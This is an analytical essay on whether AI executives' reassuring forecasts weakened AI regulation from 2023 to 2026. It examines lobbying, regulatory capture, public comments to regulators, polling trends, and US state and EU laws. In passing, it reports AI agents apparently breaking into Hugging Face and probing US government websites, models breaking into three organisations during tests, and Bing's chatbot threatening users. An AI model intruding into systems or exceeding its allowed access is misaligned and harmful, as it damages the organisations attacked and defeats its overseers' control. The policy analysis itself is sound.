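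The industry can influence officials without persuading them. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who threatened "America's advanced technological future". One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. A legislator who votes against a bill because he fears a well-funded opponent might still repeat the industry's message to reporters, saying that AI is developing gradually and there is no need to hurry.

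Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Most of their interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had reached that point, though many were concerned about the extent of the industry's influence. By contrast, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describe the largest AI companies' control of "narrative and regulation" as a significant threat to the rule of law. There were two years of lobbying between the two papers, but they also use different standards for what counts as capture.

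### Comments to regulators

Companies also submit comments to the federal agencies that draft rules, and these comments are usually public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counts the sources cited in each of 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, which cited mostly websites.

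Tran and colleagues suggest that some commenters rely on assertion or on their own authority. A chief executive's forecast that AI will feel manageable is a claim of this kind. It cites no sources, so a study that counts citations would not detect it.

The study can't show whether the comments changed any rule, because many of the 40 proceedings had not produced one. Agencies can also cite a comment without following its advice. Tran and colleagues point to research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that in about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no corresponding change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

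### Too early to legislate

Companies can also argue for delaying regulation by pointing to how little anyone knows. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) traces this argument through company statements. In 2023 OpenAI called the science of evaluating AI risks "nascent" and encouraged governments to help it mature. Anthropic, responding to California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In effect, both companies treat such evaluations as too immature to base a law on, yet use them in their voluntary safety frameworks, where a test result is supposed to trigger extra safeguards.

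Yew and Judge don't claim that the evaluations are useless, and there is a respectable reason to treat company frameworks and laws differently. If a test turns out to be bad, a company can revise its framework in a week, whereas a legislature might take years to change a law. But companies can also abandon their frameworks in a week, and the argument that the tests are immature doesn't address that.

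Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demands for more evidence have long been a delaying tactic. They ask readers to guess who wrote three similar passages. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965 and opposed action without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The third is from a letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress criticised Senate Bill 1047 for its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks".

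The resemblance shows that the argument can be misused, but many people who asked for more evidence about a supposed hazard were right to. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who makes the argument as a single camp. Their better point is that AI companies often hold the evidence that legislators are waiting for. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for instance, the company never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had corporate ties that the article did not disclose.

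Waiting for evidence before regulating is safe only if the evidence arrives before the harm. An official who insists on waiting is therefore relying on gradual change, even if he has never heard anyone predict it.

Governor Gavin Newsom made an argument similar to Anthropic's when he vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024, but his message was not a calm one. He wrote that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and Anthropic had argued that same year that the science was immature. But he also agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He signed Senate Bill 53 a year later. Newsom may have had other motives for the veto, but the reason he gave was that this bill was the wrong one, and he did not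 claim that there was plenty of time.

### Sunak's speech

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, came closer to reassurance in a speech on 26 October 2023. He said that people did not need to lose sleep "right now" over the risk of losing control of a superintelligent AI, and that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

Sunak quoted the extinction warning that Altman and other company leaders had signed, then pointed out that experts disagreed and that some thought such a disaster would never happen. He did not credit a company for either view. He argued for waiting to regulate because Britain should encourage innovation by default and because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. In the same speech he announced a public institute to test AI models, saying that companies should not be the ones to assess their own work.

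The order of events also counts against the idea that AI executives talked Sunak out of regulating. In March 2023 his government published a policy paper proposing not to put its AI principles into law at first. In May he met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the government's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. Sunak was therefore reluctant to legislate before the meeting, and he spoke more about extinction after it. Companies may have influenced the March paper, but in the months when their leaders had the most access to him, they seem to have made him more worried.

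### Vance and Sacks

US Vice President JD Vance gave a different reason for avoiding rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and told governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety regulation, since the rules might benefit the company more than the public.

In May of that year the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vance, who said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He was calmer about jobs, and compared AI to cash machines, which had not eliminated bank tellers. Economists knew that example long before ChatGPT, so he need not have got it from an AI company.

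David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made the clearest claim of any official that AI is advancing gradually. In a post on X on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote that "Doomer narratives" predicting a rapid takeoff to superintelligence had been wrong. He pointed out that the leading models performed similarly and kept overtaking one another, which he thought should not happen if one of them were rapidly improving itself. He acknowledged that this could change.

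Sacks credited the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan, who had argued that many similar models would produce a balance of power. He did not cite Altman, who disagreed with him on the facts and had written in an essay two months earlier that "the takeoff has started". Altman and Sacks agreed only that there was little cause for alarm. Sacks wrote about the machines and did not predict that superintelligence would feel normal, because he doubted that it was arriving quickly.

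Sacks's claim that rapid takeoff had failed to happen gave the administration's policy an additional justification, but it can't have caused the policy, which was older. Trump had revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and in July the White House published a plan that called for removing regulatory obstacles so that America could win the AI race. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the government, so he already knew how the industry saw things. Wei and colleagues would count his move as part of the "revolving door" between industry and government, though their interviewees disagreed about how much it mattered in AI policy.

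*AI as Normal Technology* had also appeared by then, and Sacks did not cite it either. An official who cited it would be crediting two academics, Narayanan and Kapoor, rather than a company. To use the essay as a case against regulation, the official would also have to ignore the legal duties they recommend in it.

### Shared wording and shared premises

Officials and companies may use the same words because one copied the other, both copied a third party, or the words are common. Leach pairs Dally's remark about the genie with one from Senator Cory Booker, who said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle", and presents Booker as adopting the industry's logic. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally testified at the third, in September. Dally could have taken the phrase from Booker, but both more likely took it from ordinary speech.

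Officials can oppose new AI laws, as the industry does, for reasons the industry would dislike. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislatures should rarely write new laws for new technologies. He thinks general rules against fraud and harm, applied by judges case by case, already cover most of what AI does. He also argues that large technology companies would shape any new rules to suit themselves. A legislator persuaded by Dickinson would vote the way the companies wanted, partly because she distrusted them, and her vote would not depend on how fast AI was changing.

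When a law matches what a company asked for, that is weak evidence that the company influenced it. Google asked the European Union to make clear that its AI Act did not cover open-source software, and the final law exempts free and open-source systems except in certain cases, such as high-risk uses. But many independent programmers wanted the same exemption. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the general rule that a regulation can match one group's wishes without that alone proving regulatory capture.

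### What would show influence

Distinctive wording is much better evidence than common wording that an official took an argument from a company. Suppose an observer initially puts the probability of this at 50 per cent. If 30 per cent of officials who borrowed the argument would mention a genie in a bottle, and 25 per cent of the others would too, hearing the phrase raises the probability only to about 55 per cent. If the official instead repeats an unusual 12-word sentence from the company's letter, which 5 per cent of those who borrowed the argument would do but only one in 10,000 of the others, the probability rises to 99.8 per cent.

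A term that one company invented can serve the same purpose. Anthropic coined "Constitutional AI" for a way of training models in which AI systems check outputs against a written set of principles. Yew and Judge report that documents from the European Parliament's archive unit said the method "ensures" that the AI follows those principles. The term must have come from Anthropic, directly or indirectly, and the word "ensures" makes a training method sound like a guarantee. Leach noticed the same loss of qualifications in the Senate, but here the source can be traced. However, the unit was describing a product, and nothing connects its words to anyone's view of a law.

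Nobody has traced a gradualness claim in this way. A researcher could start by searching speeches, veto messages and committee reports since June 2025 for distinctive phrases from Altman's essay. Citations would be better evidence because they would show where an official got the argument. Dated successive drafts would be the most informative. Suppose a committee report's Monday draft called for mandatory testing, a company sent a memo about smooth progress on Wednesday, and the Friday draft repeated the memo's wording and dropped the testing. The company's influence would then be hard to deny.

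Even that would not show whether the memo changed anyone's mind. The chairman might have decided on Tuesday, after a call from a donor, to drop the testing, and then used the memo to avoid writing his own explanation. Meeting records and internal emails from that week could show whether he had decided before he read the memo. Researchers can request such records from federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act does not apply to Congress.

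## Public concern, incidents and laws from 2023 to 2026

Altman's forecasts were calmest from December 2024 to mid-2025, and *The Gentle Singularity* appeared in June 2025. If forecasts of a gentle transition have weakened regulation, public alarm or demand for rules should have fallen after that, or at least risen more slowly, and laws should have been late or weak. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 offers a second test, because a visible harm might undo any calm the forecasts had produced. Both tests require records of what people told pollsters, what AI systems did, and which rules governments made.

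### Four polls that don't make a trend

Long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare, as Our World in Data points out, and most surveys capture a single moment. In 2023, 49 per cent of Americans told the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI, that development was too fast. The figure was 59 per cent in a January 2026 Fox News poll, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 71 per cent in May, according to YouGov (2026). An AP-NORC poll published in October found 64 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Because these figures come from different pollsters, the apparent 22-point rise, and the seven-point fall after AI agents attacked a company, may not reflect real changes in opinion.

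But the four organisations surveyed different groups of people in different ways. The Sentience Institute counted 19 per cent as uncertain, and excluding them raises its 49 per cent to about 60, almost exactly what Fox News found more than two years later. Wording mattered even within the Sentience Institute's survey, where 71 per cent supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37 per cent opposed it when asked about opposing it. The two figures add up to 108, so at least eight points depended on the wording.

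Polls can show a change in opinion only if they repeat the same question. Three pollsters have done this for general attitudes to AI, in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The best series on regulation and priorities is in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

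| Pollster and answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), about 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025), 74% (March 2026) |
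| Navigator Research: want more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025), 66% (October 2026) |
| Navigator Research: AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress | 7% (December 2025), 11% (August 2026), 16% (September), 21% (October) |

### Concern after June 2025

None of these series fell in the year after Altman's essay. Pew's figure rose by two points, which could easily be chance. Quinnipiac's rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, and the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent over the same period. YouGov (2026) found no significant change in expectations about jobs between September 2025 and February 2026, so people may have grown gloomier about work before the autumn, or the difference may come from the pollsters.

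Only Gallup recorded a clear dip in concern, from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025. Gallup describes two years of improving attitudes, so the improvement had begun by 2024. Altman's calm forecasts began only in December 2024, too late to have caused the dip, though they may have prolonged it. Pew found no comparable fall. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise in Pew's measure came between 2021 and 2023, and the measure has stayed high since.

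Young adults are the strongest evidence against the idea that the public has relaxed. The share of Americans under 30 who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI was 31 per cent in 2021 and 39 per cent in 2024, according to Anadolu's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Tynes, in *Pew*, reports that it reached 47 per cent in 2025 and 55 per cent in 2026. This age group uses AI tools the most. In the British experiment with ChatGPT, half an hour of use made people less worried about AI. Either several years of use have not had that effect on young Americans, or something else has outweighed it.

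The public did not become calmer, then, but it may still be less alarmed than it would have been without the reassurance. If the difference is only about half a point, as the message experiments suggested, it is too small for Pew's or Gallup's yearly surveys to detect. The polls can rule out a large calming effect, unless something else raised alarm by an equally large amount.

These claims were never very likely to have a large effect, because few people trust those who make them. In September 2026, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A month earlier, TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* described tech leaders' attempts to calm fears about jobs as not very successful. That is a journalist's impression, but it fits the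 poll result.

Many people already find AI tolerable in their own lives but worry about its effect on society. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October 2026, 57 per cent said that AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent said that it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A year earlier, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, had found that 48.6 per cent thought AI very or extremely risky for society, while only 24.1 per cent thought it so for themselves. Altman's forecast that life will feel normal is mostly about people's own lives, so a person could find it entirely accurate and still want a law.

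### The breach and what came after

OpenAI's incident report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In late September OpenAI revealed that its agents had probably also probed American government websites, according to the Associated Press. By mid-October the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harms and near-harms, had more than 260 entries for the year, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). That total is a poor measure of danger, since it also grows when more journalists look for incidents.

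Concern did not rise on Quinnipiac's question after these disclosures, although they are the sort of focusing event that might raise it. The share expecting more harm than good was 55 per cent in March and 53 per cent at the end of September. Pew's latest survey ended on 28 June, two weeks before the attack, so its 52 per cent figure cannot reflect the breach.

Urgency about AI did rise. Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, which measures urgency better than a question about worry does. The share choosing AI tripled between December 2025 and October 2026. It rose ten points between August and October, whereas chance could account for a change of roughly three points if each survey had about 1,000 respondents. AI drew level with crime and taxes but remained far behind the cost of living, which 61 per cent chose.

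The breach doesn't explain the timing of the rise very well. Navigator's August figure, which came after the disclosures by Hugging Face and Anthropic, was only four points above December's, and most of the rise came over the next two months. Most participants in the Engagious focus groups in July and August had not heard of the attack, so it can hardly have frightened them by itself.

Industry leaders changed their tone in September, when Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace. After the best-known person reassuring the public stopped doing so, more people wanted the government to act. This is the best support for the critics in the record of public opinion, because it suggests that the reassurance had somewhat reduced the public's sense of urgency.

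This is only a suggestion, because midterm candidates were fighting over data centers in the same weeks, and the White House accord and Trump's dismissal of the warnings as a "hoax" also put AI in the news. Navigator didn't ask people which of these they had in mind. Alarm from an executive may also affect people differently from calm. Those who distrust a company's chief may think he has every reason to play down a danger, and so take him more seriously when he admits to one.

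### Surveys with nothing to compare them with

Several surveys asked more directly about superintelligence or strict rules, but each was run only once. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette survey of 2,000 adults, was conducted in September and October 2025, a few months after Altman's essay. Nearly three-quarters of respondents favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, published the survey. Respondents read that critics warn of "extreme risks", which may have raised the figures.

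People who answered more questions correctly about what AI can do were more worried. Of the best informed, 79 per cent thought the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of the least informed. Those who used AI every day were more open to unrestricted development. Knowledge and familiarity seem to have opposite effects, so a company that wants a relaxed public has more to gain from people using its products than from people understanding them.

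A year later, 86 per cent of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. Given four options on pace, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a similar preference for slowing but not stopping. The 2025 and 2026 results can't be used to measure a change in opinion, but large majorities supported strict rules both before and after the breach.

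### The laws

The binding rules don't follow public concern. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, three and a half months after Altman's essay and almost ten months before the breach. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, when only 7 per cent of Americans put AI among their top five issues. The act requires the largest developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents from 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed Senate Bill 315 in 2026, also before the breach. Three of the country's most populous states therefore made AI laws during the months when reassurance should have been slowing legislators down, if the critics were right.

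This counts against the critics only to a limited extent, because legislators had begun work on these laws well before June 2025. Senate Bill 53 is a weaker successor to the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 and omits its compulsory outside audits. A calm forecast in 2025 might have affected what the states left out of their laws, even if it did not stop the laws from passing.

The European Union moved the other way. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, was due to apply its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported. The law took effect 11 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but the timing is little evidence of how Europe reacted, because the European Commission had proposed the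 delay in November 2025 on the grounds that technical standards were not ready. The same law also banned AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, a harm that everyone could already see, while the rules it delayed cover harms that depend more on prediction.

Washington's main response to the breach was the voluntary accord of 29 September 2026. The accord does not seem to have reassured voters in Georgia. In an Atlanta Journal-Constitution poll of 1,000 likely voters there between 7 and 15 October, nearly seven in ten, including 61 per cent of Republicans, said the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. House Democrats later asked companies to report incidents within 48 hours, but companies can refuse.

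Four or five months is a short time for the breach to affect the law. Most state legislatures finish their sessions by early summer, and members of Congress spent September and October campaigning. If the breach leads to a statute, 2027 is the earliest year to reasonably expect one.

### Governments that lag behind their publics

It therefore seems that from 2023 to 2026 the national government declined to do what the public wanted, rather than that the public lost interest. Evidence from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, helps show this gap between government and public. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, asking each person to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether the government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules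 would be national or international. These features varied at random, so the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

Across all seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The gaps on the other two features were about a quarter as large. Americans were among the strongest supporters of safety, and they preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which emphasises innovation and the market, fits public preferences worst of the main models, even among Americans.

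They also compared ordinary respondents with an "elite" group who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs. Both groups put safety before innovation, but the elite group felt less strongly about it, though it was more inclined to give government the authority. Legislators and their staff come largely from this group. If they judge the risk by the views of people like themselves, they could hold back on regulation without any company persuading them.

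Weak pressure from voters may also explain part of the gap. Politicians can ignore a preference at little political risk when voters don't rank it highly, and until the autumn of 2026 about nine in ten Americans left AI out of their top five issues. Many also doubt that the government could do the job. In the Fox News polls, 39 per cent were confident in 2023 that the federal government could regulate AI properly, and 36 per cent were in January 2026. When Navigator asked whom people most trusted to regulate AI, 48 per cent included independent experts and only 33 per cent included a new federal agency.

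### Other explanations for the lack of federal law

Officials cite competition with China first. Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times. Most respondents in the CBS News poll also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, even though they wanted development to slow down. Unlike the White House, however, the public puts human control of AI ahead of competition with China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults think the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half give that much importance to competing with China.

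Industry money is another possibility. Leading the Future, the political action committee that campaigned against Alex Bores, could have an effect without changing many election results, because members of Congress may avoid the subject for fear of being targeted too. But such spending has limits when voters are annoyed. Before the 2026 midterms, some Republican candidates distanced themselves from Trump's approach to AI, especially his support for data centers, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*.

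A third obstacle is the dispute over whether federal law should override state law. On 1 July 2025, three weeks after *The Gentle Singularity* appeared, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The dispute can block a federal law even if most senators want one. Suppose that 70 senators favour binding federal rules, but 40 of them will vote only for a bill that leaves state laws in place and the other 30 only for a bill that overrides them. Neither bill would get the 60 votes it needs, and the lack of a law could be mistaken for a lack of concern in the Senate.

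Finally, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to pass binding rules over the president's veto. Public disapproval has not changed his position much so far, though 67 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI.

### Why the American sequence can't separate them

From January 2025 onwards, Trump was in office, officials talked about winning a race with China, the industry organised its political spending, and Altman's public statements were at their calmest. Each of these would make a federal law less likely, and no such law was passed. Because they overlapped, it is not possible to tell how much the calm statements contributed. That would require a period without those statements in which everything else stayed the same, and the United States had none between 2023 and 2026.

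The closest example of a period without such reassurance is 2023 and 2024. Altman was warning of extinction and asking for licences, concern among older Americans had just risen sharply, and President Joe Biden had signed an executive order requiring developers to report safety tests. Congress still passed no law on frontier AI. This is evidence that something other than reassurance can block federal legislation by itself. Reassurance could also have been enough to block it later, but removing the reassurance alone would probably not have produced a law.

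Californians and New Yorkers heard the same forecasts as everyone else, and their legislatures passed laws while Congress did not. Reassurance from AI companies can't explain that difference, since state and federal legislators both heard it. The president's veto, the Senate's 60-vote rule and the argument over overriding state law can explain it, because they apply only in Washington. But if no executive had promised a manageable future, both the states and Congress might have passed stronger laws, and this comparison can't test that.

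Comparing countries doesn't isolate the effect of Altman's message either. Europe, which has no President Trump, postponed some of the main duties in its existing comprehensive AI law. But European officials had also heard Altman, along with complaints from companies on both continents about cost and competitiveness. His essay was available everywhere on the day he published it, so no country can serve as a comparison case that never heard the message.
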